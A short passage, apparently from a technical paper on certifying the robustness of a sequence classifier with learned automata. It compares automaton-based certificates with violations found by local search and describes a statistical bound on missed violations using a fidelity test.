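The program using local search found a real violation in two of the cases that the solver had certified as robust using its automata, probably because the two runs drew different random sequences or learned different automata. Anyone can check a reported violation using the pair of sequences that comes with it, but a finding of robustness depends on the sample and the automaton.

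For the neighbourhood of one source sequence, the bound on missed violations extends the certificate from the automaton to the network. The analyst first uses the cheapest-path check to confirm that the automaton gives every neighbour the same label as the source. If a fidelity test on fresh neighbours then shows that the automaton and the network disagree at a rate of at most ε, the network changes its label on at most a fraction ε of the neighbourhood, at the test's confidence level.
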